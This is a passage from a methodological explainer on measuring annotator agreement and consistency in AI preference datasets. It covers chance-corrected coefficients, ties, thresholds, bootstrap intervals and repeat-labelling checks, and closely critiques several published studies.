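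An auditor needs at least four labels per pair to test for unequal difficulty. With three, the share of unanimous pairs follows directly from raw agreement, so it adds no information. At 63 percent agreement, annotators should split two against two on 21 percent of pairs if all pairs are equally difficult, and on 28 percent in the mixture of obvious pairs and coin tosses. An auditor cannot detect a bias that all the annotators share by collecting more labels from them.

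### The reliability of a majority label

Raw agreement shows how well one annotator's label predicts another's. A developer who trains on majority labels needs to know how often a second group of the same size would reach the same majority. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) define k-rater reliability as the chance-corrected agreement between two repetitions of a label that combines k people's ratings. They argue that many datasets are more reliable than reported, because the reported figure is only for single ratings.

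Wong and Paritosh use the example of WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people rated for similarity from 1 to 10. Researchers use only the average of the 13 ratings. Wong and Paritosh twice collected 13 new ratings for every pair and compared the two collections. Reliability was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for the averages of 13.

For averages, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts this improvement without a second collection. If r is the reliability of a single rating, the reliability of the average of k ratings is

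kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.574 and k = 13, the formula gives 0.946, close to the measured value. Wong and Paritosh found that its predictions matched the measurements well even when they estimated r from only two ratings per word pair.

Most preference labels are choices between A and B, and developers combine them by majority vote. Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent coefficient for majority votes, but the simple model with a single q gives a rough estimate. If two annotators agree 63 percent of the time, the majority votes of two separate groups of three would agree 74 percent of the time, and those of two groups of five would agree 82 percent of the time. If instead 26 percent of pairs are obvious and the rest are coin tosses, agreement stays at 63 percent however many people vote. If annotators share biases, the majority votes of larger groups agree more often but contain the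 same mistakes.

Measuring the reliability directly is safer. A developer who plans to train on the majority vote of three labels can collect six labels for each pair in a random sample, split each six at random into two groups of three, and count how often the two majorities match. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting the reliability of both single and combined ratings, since the first describes the labelling process and the second the data that people use. OpenAI usually collected one label per summarisation pair, so the single-label figure of 72 percent is the relevant one for most of its training data. Lv and colleagues trained on majority votes, but their 71.4 percent is the agreement between individual experts. The agreement between two separate panels of three could be higher, and measuring it would take three more labels per pair on a sample.

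## Correcting agreement for chance, ties and strength of preference

Raw agreement rates aren't directly comparable between forms with different numbers of options, because guessing produces less agreement when there are more options. Chance agreement also rises when one label is very common. If two annotators each tick "safe" on a random 95 percent of responses, they agree 90.5 percent of the time without reading anything.

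Chance-corrected coefficients put such cases on one scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of them share a formula. If Ao is the observed agreement and Ae the expected agreement,

coefficient = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae).

The numerator is how far agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. When OpenAI asked people to pick the best of four texts, they agreed 38 percent of the time. If chance means that all four texts are equally likely to be picked, this gives (0.38 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.17. Anthropic's 63 percent agreement on two options gives 0.26.

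### Different ideas of chance

The coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate Ae. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) compares most of them by what they assume about how annotators would distribute their labels if they chose by chance alone.

| Coefficient | Basis of expected agreement | Annotators | Missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Every label is equally likely | Two | No |
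| Scott's pi | How often the two annotators together use each label | Two | No |
| Cohen's kappa | How often each annotator uses each label | Two | No |
| Fleiss' kappa | How often all annotators together use each label | Any number, but the same for every pair | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | As for Fleiss' kappa, with a correction for small samples | Any number | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | A quantity that shrinks as one label becomes dominant | Any number | Yes, in its general version |

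Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to more annotators, not Cohen's kappa.

In the earlier table of six pairs, annotator 1 chose A, B, A, B, A, A and annotator 4 chose A, B, B, B, A, B. They agreed on four of the six, so Ao is 0.667.

- **Cohen's kappa.** Annotator 1 chose A four times out of six, and annotator 4 twice. By chance, both would choose A with probability 4/6 × 2/6 = 0.222, and both would choose B with the same probability. Ae is 0.444, and kappa is (0.667 − 0.444) / 0.556 = 0.40.
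- **Scott's pi.** Together they used A for six labels out of twelve. Ae is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and pi is 0.33.
- **Krippendorff's alpha.** This is 1 minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement. After drawing one of the twelve labels, 6 of the remaining 11 differ from it, so expected disagreement is 6/11 = 0.545. Observed disagreement is 2/6 = 0.333, and alpha is 1 − 0.333/0.545 = 0.39.
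- **Gwet's AC1.** With two labels, Ae is 2p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of A. Here that is 0.5, so AC1 is also 0.33.

For all four annotators in that table, Fleiss' kappa is 0.27 and alpha is 0.30. If annotator 4 had skipped pair 6, Fleiss' kappa would no longer apply, but alpha could still be computed from the remaining 23 labels and would be 0.32. Alpha drops only pairs with a single label, which makes it convenient for a dataset like HelpSteer2, where pairs have three to five labels.

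The gap between alpha and pi comes from the tiny sample. With 600 pairs in the same proportions, alpha would be 0.334. But Cohen's kappa would stay at 0.40, because its chance correction allows for some disagreement between a person who often picks A and one who often picks B.

Artstein and Poesio illustrate this with two stock analysts, an optimist who tends to say "buy" and a pessimist who tends to say "sell". These analysts agree less often than two neutral analysts would, but when they do agree, their advice deserves more trust. Artstein and Poesio therefore recommend pi or alpha for measuring reliability, meaning how well other annotators would reproduce the labels. The choice matters less with more annotators. In their own study with 18 people, the two approaches never differed beyond the third decimal place.

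### Twice the agreement minus one

Most preference datasets need a much simpler calculation, because "A" and "B" are only names. If a developer decides at random which response is A, the better response is A about half the time. Annotators who have to choose will then use each label about half the time, whatever their tastes. Expected agreement is ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½, so

coefficient = (Ao − ½) / (1 − ½) = 2Ao − 1.

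Every coefficient in the table gives this value, apart from alpha's small-sample correction.

Lv and colleagues' data on research reports are a good test, since they randomised which report appeared as "Report 1" and barred ties. Their raw agreement of 71.4 percent implies a coefficient of 0.428, which matches the Fleiss' kappa they report. Their average Cohen's kappa between two experts is slightly lower, at 0.412. The 16 experts form 120 pairings, which would share about 141 report pairs each on average. A plain average gives pairings that shared only a few report pairs the same weight as the rest, which may explain the difference.

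The formula is less accurate if annotators favour one label. If both annotators pick the left-hand response 60 percent of the time, expected agreement is 0.52, and raw agreement of 70 percent gives a kappa of 0.375 instead of 0.40. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of how to calibrate AI judges, reports 72.1 percent agreement between people picking winners and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.421, where the formula predicts 0.442. A 60–40 split between the two labels would account for the gap, so an auditor would want to know how the developers decided which response got which label.

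For forced choices, kappa adds no information to raw agreement. It only changes the scale, which makes differences look twice as large. Lv and colleagues found a kappa of 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts, which correspond to raw agreement of about 75 percent and 67 percent.

If annotators all know the answer on some pairs and guess at random on the rest, kappa is the share of pairs on which they know the answer. The experts' kappa of 0.428 would then mean that they knew the answer on about 43 percent of pairs, but three labels per pair are too few to show whether difficulty varies in this way.

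**Storing the preferred response first makes the coefficient meaningless.** Many datasets do this, labeling the responses "chosen" and "rejected". Suppose an auditor coded each expert's label as "chosen" if it matched the majority and "rejected" if it didn't. All three experts agreed on 57.8 percent of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so observed agreement is 0.719 and 86 percent of the labels would be "chosen". Expected agreement would rise to 0.758, above observed agreement, and kappa would fall to −0.16 even though the experts' preferences hadn't changed.

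With three annotators, this coding makes kappa negative at every level of agreement except perfect agreement, where kappa is undefined. If each annotator's own preferred response came first in the file, every label would read "A" and agreement would appear to be 100 percent. An auditor can avoid both errors by giving each response a fixed identifier, assigning the names A and B at random within each pair, and recoding every label to match. The auditor could also report 2Ao − 1 instead of kappa.

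### High agreement, low kappa

Preference datasets often include labels with a fixed meaning, such as whether a response is harmful or contains an error. These labels do need the full formula, because one answer may be much more common than the other.

Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, built a benchmark that tests when an AI assistant should act on a preference it remembers. To check their materials, they asked two annotators whether the user's request was natural and answerable in each of 400 situations. One annotator said yes to 397 and the other to 394, and they never objected to the same situation. They therefore agreed on 391 situations, or 97.75 percent. Expected agreement was

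397/400 × 394/400 + 3/400 × 6/400 = 97.77 percent,

which gives a kappa of −0.010.

The same two people agreed on 99.25 percent of situations when they judged whether the preference applied. Kappa for that question was 0.985, because the benchmark pairs each situation where the preference applies with one where it doesn't, which puts chance agreement at about 50 percent. When they judged whether the preference was still valid, both said yes in all 400 cases, so kappa was undefined.

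Kappa is also unstable when one answer is rare. If the two annotators had made the same number of objections but had one in common, kappa would have been 0.21 instead of −0.01, and with two in common it would have been 0.44. *The Kappa Statistic* (Di Eugenio and Glass, 2004) discusses this effect of prevalence and the effect of annotators using labels at different rates.

Artstein and Poesio accept that kappa can be low when most labels are correct, but they argue that the low value is justified. Reliability requires that annotators can tell categories apart, and when nearly every item belongs to one category, they can agree without being able to do so. They show that when one label is rare, kappa is approximately the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave. That share was zero for the requests in PairPref.

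Artstein gives another example, a text of over 19,000 words and symbols, of which only about 200 belong to passages that rename a gene. Two annotators who marked completely different sets of 200 would still agree that 98 percent of the text does not rename a gene.

The argument for AC1 is that annotators shouldn't score near zero merely because their material contains few exceptions. *ragR* (2026), which describes software for evaluating AI answers based on retrieved documents, explains that AC1's chance term shrinks as one label becomes dominant, so the coefficient stays close to raw agreement. With two labels, the chance term is 0.5 when they are equally common, 0.18 when one makes up 90 percent, and 0.02 when it makes up 99 percent. For the requests in PairPref, AC1 would be 0.98.

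But AC1 would also be about 0.98 for the two gene annotators, who had no rare labels in common. That value is misleading if the labels are meant to find gene names or harmful responses.

Reporting agreement on the rare label directly is more informative. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, annotators answered yes to a yes-or-no question only 11.8 percent of the time. Kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. These figures imply that raw agreement was about 88 percent, and that when one annotator said yes, another said yes only about 48 percent of the time. For a developer who needs the "yes" cases, the 48 percent figure is far more useful than either coefficient.

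For forced choices between randomly named responses, nobody has to settle this argument. Expected agreement is one half under both kappa and AC1.

### Ties and strength of preference

Suppose annotators use a five-point scale: A much better, A slightly better, tie, B slightly better, B much better. One annotator chooses "A slightly better" and another chooses "tie". Whether this counts as disagreement, and how much, depends on the auditor's method.

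An auditor can drop pairs with a tie and ignore strength, or count "tie" as a third label. Weighted coefficients give each disagreement a size between 0 and 1. The coefficient is 1 minus the ratio of the average observed disagreement to the average disagreement expected by chance. Linear weights are the number of steps between the two labels divided by the maximum, which is four on a five-point scale. Quadratic weights are the squares of the linear weights.

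Ordinal alpha measures the distance between two points on the scale by counting the labels annotators gave from one point to the other, including only half of those at the two points themselves. It then squares this distance. The table assumes that annotators use the five labels 15, 30, 10, 30 and 15 percent of the time. "A slightly better" and "tie" are then 15 + 5 = 20 percentage points apart, and the two ends of the scale are 85 percentage points apart, so the disagreement between "A slightly better" and "tie" is (20/85)² = 0.06 of the maximum.

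| Two labels on the same pair | Ties dropped | Tie as third label | Linear | Quadratic | Ordinal alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much, A slightly | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| A slightly, tie | Excluded | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| A slightly, B slightly | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| A much, tie | Excluded | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A much, B much | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Linear and quadratic weights ignore the midpoint of the scale. "A slightly" and "B slightly" are two steps apart, as are "A much" and "tie", so the two pairs count as equal disagreements. For a developer who discards strength before training, the first pair is a more serious disagreement because it produces opposite training labels. Ordinal alpha makes the problem slightly worse when ties are rare. Weighted coefficients suit developers who train on the strength of preference. Other developers would learn more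 from the agreement on direction and the rate of ties.

The method also affects the result for a whole dataset. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, two annotators prefer the same response in 60 pairs and opposite responses in 20. Both declare a tie in 5, and only one does in 15. The coefficients below assume that the two annotators declare ties equally often and that each chooses A as often as B.

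| Method | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every pair with a tie | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| Tie as a third label | 0.350 | 0.602 | 0.42 |
| Linear weights | 0.275 | 0.492 | 0.44 |
| Quadratic weights | 0.238 | 0.438 | 0.46 |
| No tie option, so indifferent annotators guess | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.40 |

Ordinal alpha is also 0.46 here because its distances match the quadratic weights when there are only three labels and they are used this evenly. Dropping ties gives the highest value because it removes pairs on which an annotator was unsure.

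Zhang and colleagues report a quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. MultiPref's annotators compared two responses and could declare a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response separately, so Zhang and colleagues counted a difference of 1 between the two scores as a slight preference and 2 or more as a significant one. As with raw agreement, the higher figure doesn't prove that HelpSteer2 had better annotators. Neither weighted figure is comparable with the unweighted 0.428 for research reports.

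If annotators use the scale in similar ways, quadratic weighted kappa is roughly the share of the variation in labels that comes from differences between the pairs. In MultiPref, these differences account for about 27 percent of the variation in single labels, and the rest comes from the annotators and from chance. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts that averaging raises reliability to 0.59 with four MultiPref labels and to 0.66 with three HelpSteer2 labels.

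Taking the difference between an annotator's two ratings removes that annotator's general generosity or strictness. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of how people rate emotionally expressive AI output, the three annotators differed in generosity, with average ratings of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Their ratings had correlations of about 0.17, which the researchers initially reported as low but positive agreement. But correlation ignores constant differences between annotators, and ordinal alpha, which counts them, was only 0.014. Taking differences would have removed the effect of generosity, but probably wouldn't have made the data reliable, because the annotators also favoured different AI systems.

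The same dispute arises when ratings fall in a narrow range as when labels are rare. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), annotators scored the output of three models from 0 to 10. Mean alpha across the criteria was 0.157, but AC2, the weighted version of AC1, averaged 0.764. On coherence, alpha was −0.043 even though the annotators' scores differed by only 0.46 points on average. The study attributes the low alphas more to the narrow range of scores than to large disagreements.

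That's a reasonable defence if the purpose is to show that all the output is good, but it doesn't help someone who wants to build preference pairs from the scores. If two responses differ by half a point, and two annotators scoring the same response also differ by half a point, the choice of winner is mostly noise. The low alpha is the better indicator of that problem.

### Where the cut-offs come from

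Lv and colleagues describe their kappa as "moderate", a term from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On that scale, values up to 0.2 are slight, up to 0.4 fair, up to 0.6 moderate, up to 0.8 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch gave no evidence for these boundaries. According to Artstein and Poesio, the scale became the best-known convention in medical diagnosis, while language researchers mostly adopted a stricter rule from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts.

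The stricter rule comes from Krippendorff, who in 1980 treated values above 0.8 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. He was very cautious about the lower limit, and in 2004 he called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Artstein and Poesio call choosing an adequate level "little more than a black art".

For forced choices, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.8 requires 90 percent raw agreement, and 0.67 requires about 83 percent. Among the published rates for AI responses in the previous section, only *RMB*'s 86 percent on harmlessness passes the lower cut-off. There are at least three reasons why these cut-offs don't transfer to preference data, so falling below them doesn't make a dataset worthless.

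**The agreement coefficient depends on the pairs being compared.** On OpenAI's summaries, the same researchers doing the same task had a coefficient of about 0.30 ("fair") when the two summaries were similar and about 0.60 (the top of "moderate") when they were less similar.

Content analysts want coders to apply written definitions in the same way, so any disagreement is a fault in the coders or the definitions. Preference annotators, however, may disagree because they want different things. If 70 percent of people consistently prefer one response in every pair and 30 percent consistently prefer the other, kappa is only 0.16, or "slight", even though every label accurately records the annotator's preference.

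Developers often use combined labels. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for a single annotator's grade was 0.571, below Krippendorff's threshold. But a panel's average grade had a reliability of 0.802, and the study used panel averages and majority verdicts in its analyses.

The labels also obscure how low some of the values are. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which tracked how people read responses while comparing them, found an alpha of 0.25 and calls this "fair" and typical of subjective tasks. If annotators must choose between two responses randomly named A and B, that alpha corresponds to 62.5 percent agreement, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

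A developer can calculate how many labels to collect per pair instead of relying on the cut-off. Suppose the goal is to estimate, with a reliability of 0.8, what share of annotators prefers A. By the Spearman-Brown formula, this takes six labels per pair if the coefficient for single labels is 0.428, and twelve if it is 0.25. Whether the extra labels are worth paying for depends on how the data will be used.

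### Intervals that resample prompts

Every coefficient needs a margin of error. For forced choices, this margin is twice the margin for raw agreement. In the earlier example of 65 percent agreement on 400 pairs, the coefficient is 0.30, give or take 0.09 if the pairs are independent and 0.15 if they come in groups of six per prompt. The wider interval runs from "slight" to "moderate" agreement.

Weighted coefficients and alpha have no such simple formula, so auditors usually estimate the interval by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the coefficient on many random resamples of the data:

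1. Draw prompts at random from the dataset, with replacement, until the sample has as many prompts as the original. Some prompts will appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each prompt drawn, include all its pairs and all their labels.
3. Recalculate the coefficient, including its expected term.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, then take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

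Drawing whole prompts keeps related labels together, which avoids the overly narrow interval that drawing single labels or pairs would produce. Lu and colleagues likewise kept the two related situations in each item of their benchmark together when resampling. Their 5,000 resamples gave an interval of 0.965 to 1.000 around the kappa of 0.985.

Lv and colleagues, who had one pair per prompt, report an interval of 0.412 to 0.444, which is narrow because they had 5,651 pairs. They also flagged any batch of labels with a kappa below 0.4 for review, but the interval for a single batch is far wider. If each batch had 100 pairs, about a third of batches would fall below 0.4 by chance even if every expert worked as well as usual.

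Bootstrapping can't reveal cases that are missing from the data. The annotators who judged the requests in PairPref never objected to the same situation, so no resample can contain a shared objection or have a kappa above zero. The bootstrap interval for kappa would be narrow, although one shared objection would have raised it to 0.21.

Resampling prompts also leaves the annotators fixed, so the interval describes what the same people would do with new prompts. An auditor can check how much alpha depends on particular annotators by leaving out one at a time. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581 whichever annotator was left out. A dataset with only three or four annotators can't produce a trustworthy interval for how new annotators would behave, however many prompts it has.

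## Checking whether annotators repeat their own choices

The coefficients so far measure agreement between different annotators. To find out whether an annotator would make the same choice again, a developer has to ask that annotator a second time. There are four ways to do this, which either repeat the question exactly or change one thing about it.

| Check | What the annotator sees the second time | What a changed answer suggests |
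|---|---|---|
| Time | The same pair, after a gap | No preference, a weak one, or carelessness |
| Position | The same pair with left and right swapped | A habit of picking one side, or reading only one response |
| Wording | The same content or question in other words | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind |
| Format | The same responses, rated separately instead of compared | Attention to different qualities in each format |

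In the last three checks, time passes between the two choices in addition to the deliberate change. The baseline for these checks is therefore an exact repeat after the same gap. If annotators repeat 75 percent of their choices when nothing changes and 70 percent when the responses swap sides, position accounts for only 5 of the 30 percentage points of failures.

Ghafouri and colleagues take their explanations for these failures from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion to report, which is called a non-attitude. A constructed preference is a judgment someone forms when asked. In experiments with gambles, for example, people chose one gamble but put a higher value on the other. Ghafouri and colleagues read failures over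 time as signs of non-attitudes and failures under rewording as signs of constructed preferences. But the checks only show that an answer changed, and someone with no preference will also fail the wording check.

An annotator who picks at random repeats half their choices on average, and one who favors one response in every pair but picks it only 75 percent of the time repeats 62.5 percent. Telling these two annotators apart takes about 60 repeated pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated pairs per annotator, but with 20, a measured repeat rate of 75 percent has a margin of error of 19 points.

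### Swapping sides and changing words

Suppose an annotator has firm preferences on 80 percent of pairs and clicks the left-hand response on the rest. Repeating the pairs exactly gives 100 percent agreement, and repeating them with the responses swapped gives 80 percent. The gap between the two rates measures how much position affects the annotator's choices. With 100 repeats of each kind, a gap of 10 points has a margin of error of about 12 points, so a trial this small can detect only a strong position bias.

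If the developer randomises the order of responses throughout, an easier check is to count how often each annotator picks the left-hand one. With 500 choices, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. The developer should count separately for each annotator, because opposite habits cancel out in the total.

Annotators in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) preferred the first response 43 percent of the time and the second 37 percent. They also rated each response separately, and 23 percent of the ratings for first responses were top marks, against 16 percent for second responses. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the first responses were better. That is probably right, but there could also be a small position effect, which could only be ruled out by showing the pairs in both orders.

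A developer can test whether wording affects annotators' choices by rewording either the question or the material. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking both "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" Replacing "accurate" with "accurate and complete" would not be a fair test, because it adds a criterion. Giving each version to half the annotators shows whether the wording changes the average judgment. To find out how many annotators change their answers, the developer has to give each annotator both versions, in separate sessions.

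### How long to wait

Annotators who remember their first answer may simply repeat it. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that reported repeat agreement. Fifteen of these didn't give enough information to tell how much time passed between the two rounds, and in most of the others annotators repeated items within the same session.

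Two of the 56 studies compared different gaps between annotators' first and repeat choices. One used gaps of a week, two weeks and a month, and the other used gaps from a few minutes to a few days. In both, annotators became less consistent as the gap grew. They may have forgotten their earlier choices or changed their judgments, and neither study shows how long the gap must be before memory no longer affects the repeat choice.

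Abercrombie and colleagues used a two-week gap between repeats in their own experiment, which seems a reasonable default. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend one to two weeks for research. For routine work, they recommend at least 20 other items between repeats, preferably with the repeat in a different session. They don't test the 20-item figure, and annotators may remember a striking response for much longer. Developers can vary the gap to check whether repeat agreement is still falling at the longest gap.

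Long gaps between rounds also cause annotators to drop out. Of the 30 crowdworkers who began the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks. They gave the same label in both rounds 74.2 percent of the time, ranging from 69.2 percent for judging sentiment to 80.5 percent for deciding whether a word refers to something. Individual workers' rates ranged from 67.5 to 81.5 percent, so a few careless workers don't explain the result. But the researchers had picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so ordinary texts would probably give higher rates.

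For comparison, the one expert who annotated medieval Latin grammar in *Correction as Annotation* (2026) analyzed identical phrases the same way 99 to 100 percent of the time when they recurred weeks or months later. Grammar has fixed rules. The author also considers these figures an upper limit, because repeated phrases are the easiest to treat consistently. Rates differ so much between tasks that no single figure can serve as a pass mark for preference data.

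### Rating the same responses instead of comparing them

Some developers build preference pairs from separate ratings, which makes sense only if ratings and comparisons produce the same winners. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both for 500 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6 percent of pairs, which the researchers call an inconsistency problem.

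One group of 13 people did the ratings and a different group of 13 made the comparisons, so this didn't test whether individuals repeat their own choices. Most of the mismatches were pairs with a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The two formats gave opposite winners for 14.2 percent of pairs. Among pairs with a winner in both formats, the winner was the same 66 percent of the time.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half a mark when only one side declared a tie. Agreement was 62.7 percent. Scored the same way, agreement between the two formats is 63.1 percent, so changing the format seems to add little to the disagreement already present between people. It may add some, because the labels for each format combined three people's judgments, and two panels should agree more than a panel and one person.

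In a better test, Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 graduate students both rate and compare responses from 720 items in Anthropic's dataset, at different times and in a different order.

| | Same result | Opposite winners | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator's ratings and comparisons | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |
| Two annotators' comparisons | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| Two annotators' ratings | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |

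Annotators reversed their own choices across formats less often than two annotators contradicted each other within a format. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that rating and comparing may measure different things. The study can't establish this, because nobody compared the same pairs twice. The change of format reduced consistency by 5 percentage points if the students would have repeated 65 percent of their comparisons in the same format, and by 30 points if they would have repeated 90 percent.

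### Different scores for similar content

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable preferences in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies out of 100, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored how harmful various prompts were. They used a language model to measure how similar prompts were in meaning, then counted the similar pairs where the same annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 out of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent).

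Many of these differences may be justified. The similarity threshold for PRISM was 0.9, where 1 means identical, and only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, the annotator scored two different responses, and one may have been better.

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the threshold there was only 0.7. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected four of those pairs to get different scores. One pair, for example, asked for two descriptions of animal cruelty, one much more graphic than the other. About 106 of the 240 differences were in the expected direction, and the study's appendix classes them as consistent. The main text defines "consistent" differently for these pairs, but that definition would imply about 370 differences of more than 15 points, so the figures must be based on the appendix's definition.

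The study also reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of similar pairs, compared with an overall rate of 20 percent. The two figures may describe different data, since a robustness check with the same threshold of 0.9 lists 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM, not 683, and 54.9 percent of them are inconsistent. A less likely explanation is that a few very consistent people contributed most of the pairs.

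The average difference in PRISM, 23.7 points, also seems to have been calculated from the larger set. If it came from the 683 pairs, the inconsistent pairs would have to differ by more than 60 points on average, even if all the others differed by 14. The paper doesn't explain where the extra pairs come from. Because the researchers matched prompts, the larger set may consist largely of different replies to the same prompt, and an annotator with firm preferences should score those differently.

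Ghafouri and colleagues consider the finding robust because the rate in PRISM stays between 54 and 55 percent whether the similarity threshold is 0.6 or 1. But if these differences were lapses in otherwise stable judgments, identical prompts should get closer scores than loosely related ones. The study doesn't report how often one annotator's scores for unrelated prompts differ by 15 points. If that also happens about 54 percent of the time, the measure only shows how widely people spread their scores.

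### The 44 identical cases

The best evidence in the study comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, two scores at least 15 points apart. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted the cases by probable cause.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
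| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as a misread task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

These cases show that one person's scores for identical text can differ widely. We can't tell how often this happens, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases and don't report how many identical replies received similar scores. The three scores for the greeting form three pairs, so one person may account for three of the 44 cases.

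The classification is less secure because the researchers did it themselves and used the type of content as one of their criteria. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so their finding that all 18 cases with generic content were non-attitudes largely follows from that rule. They acknowledge that the classification required interpretation and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same.

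A changed score may not mean a changed preference. Someone can be sure that "Hi there!" is a perfectly good greeting but unsure whether to give it 50 or 100, and they might still always prefer it to a rude reply. PRISM's annotators also scored replies during a conversation, so the earlier exchanges may have affected their scores.

### Reworded prompts

Three of the seven PluriHarms pairs contained requests that the researchers considered the same but worded differently. An annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 observations, or 16.7 percent. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

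The averages suggest that these swings had different causes. For the reactor prompts, the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7 with the second wording, so the wording probably did matter. It may also have changed the apparent request, since the second version asks about maximising power output, which could sound like ordinary engineering to a layperson. For two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22 percent of annotators changed their score by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. The swings went both ways and cancelled out, which looks more like unstable scoring than a shared reaction to the wording. It's hard to separate unstable scoring from the effect of wording without exact repeats as a baseline.

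On the four pairs in which the researchers expected the prompts to differ, annotators scored the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 31 of 392 observations. The researchers take these reversals as signs of non-attitudes (answers given without a real opinion), but a single researcher decided which prompt in each pair was worse.

### Whether consistent annotators are harsher

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 percent of PluriHarms prompts. For this result, they measured inconsistency differently. They grouped the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy and, for each annotator, divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected in a random selection of that annotator's scores. They treat a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences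 and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest, and the correlation between ratio and average score was −0.65.

The calculation measures how uniform an annotator's scores are within a theme, without repeating any prompt. Uniformity can be very different from stability. Suppose one annotator gives 100 to every prompt that belongs to a theme and 0 to harmless prompts that belong to none. The ratio is 0 in every theme, which counts as perfectly consistent. Another annotator gives 20 to mild prompts and 90 to severe ones in every theme, and would do the same next month. This annotator's ratio is about 1, which counts as having hardly any preferences.

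An annotator who gave every prompt 100 would have a ratio of zero divided by zero, and the study gives no rule for this case. An annotator who gave 100 almost every time would have a low average ratio if the exceptions fell outside the themes or clustered in a few of them, but a ratio of about 1 if they were scattered at random. Scores near the maximum could therefore produce the link between consistency and harshness. One test would be to check whether annotators with low ratios also score the more severe of two prompts higher, which someone who always answers 100 would not do.

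The flips don't show that filtering improved the verdicts. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. The annotators who remained after filtering were harsher, so some prompts would cross that line whether or not the new verdicts were better. The researchers also didn't compare the result with removing half the annotators at random, which could flip verdicts too. If 55 out of 100 annotators call a prompt harmful, most of a random 50 of the 100 will call it not harmful more than 10 percent of the time.

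The figures also have problems. The appendix reports 17 flipped prompts without giving the total, and 17 is not 18.6 percent of any whole number of prompts. The abstract says that filtering shifts average scores by over 13 points, but that is the difference between the average scores of the two halves of the annotators. Removing one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

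### Inattention and noise

A simpler explanation for all these inconsistencies is that annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer clear-cut items consistently, but they give no figures for this. They also point out that inconsistency varies with content and wording. That doesn't rule out inattention, since people may well skim a greeting and read a political argument carefully.

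Another objection is that a better statistical model of noise could account for the inconsistencies. The researchers reply that non-attitudes and constructed preferences need different treatment, and that inconsistent annotators tend to give lower harm scores, which a standard noise model handles badly. The second argument depends on the variance ratio, so it is only as reliable as that measure. A model could also give each annotator their own level of harshness.

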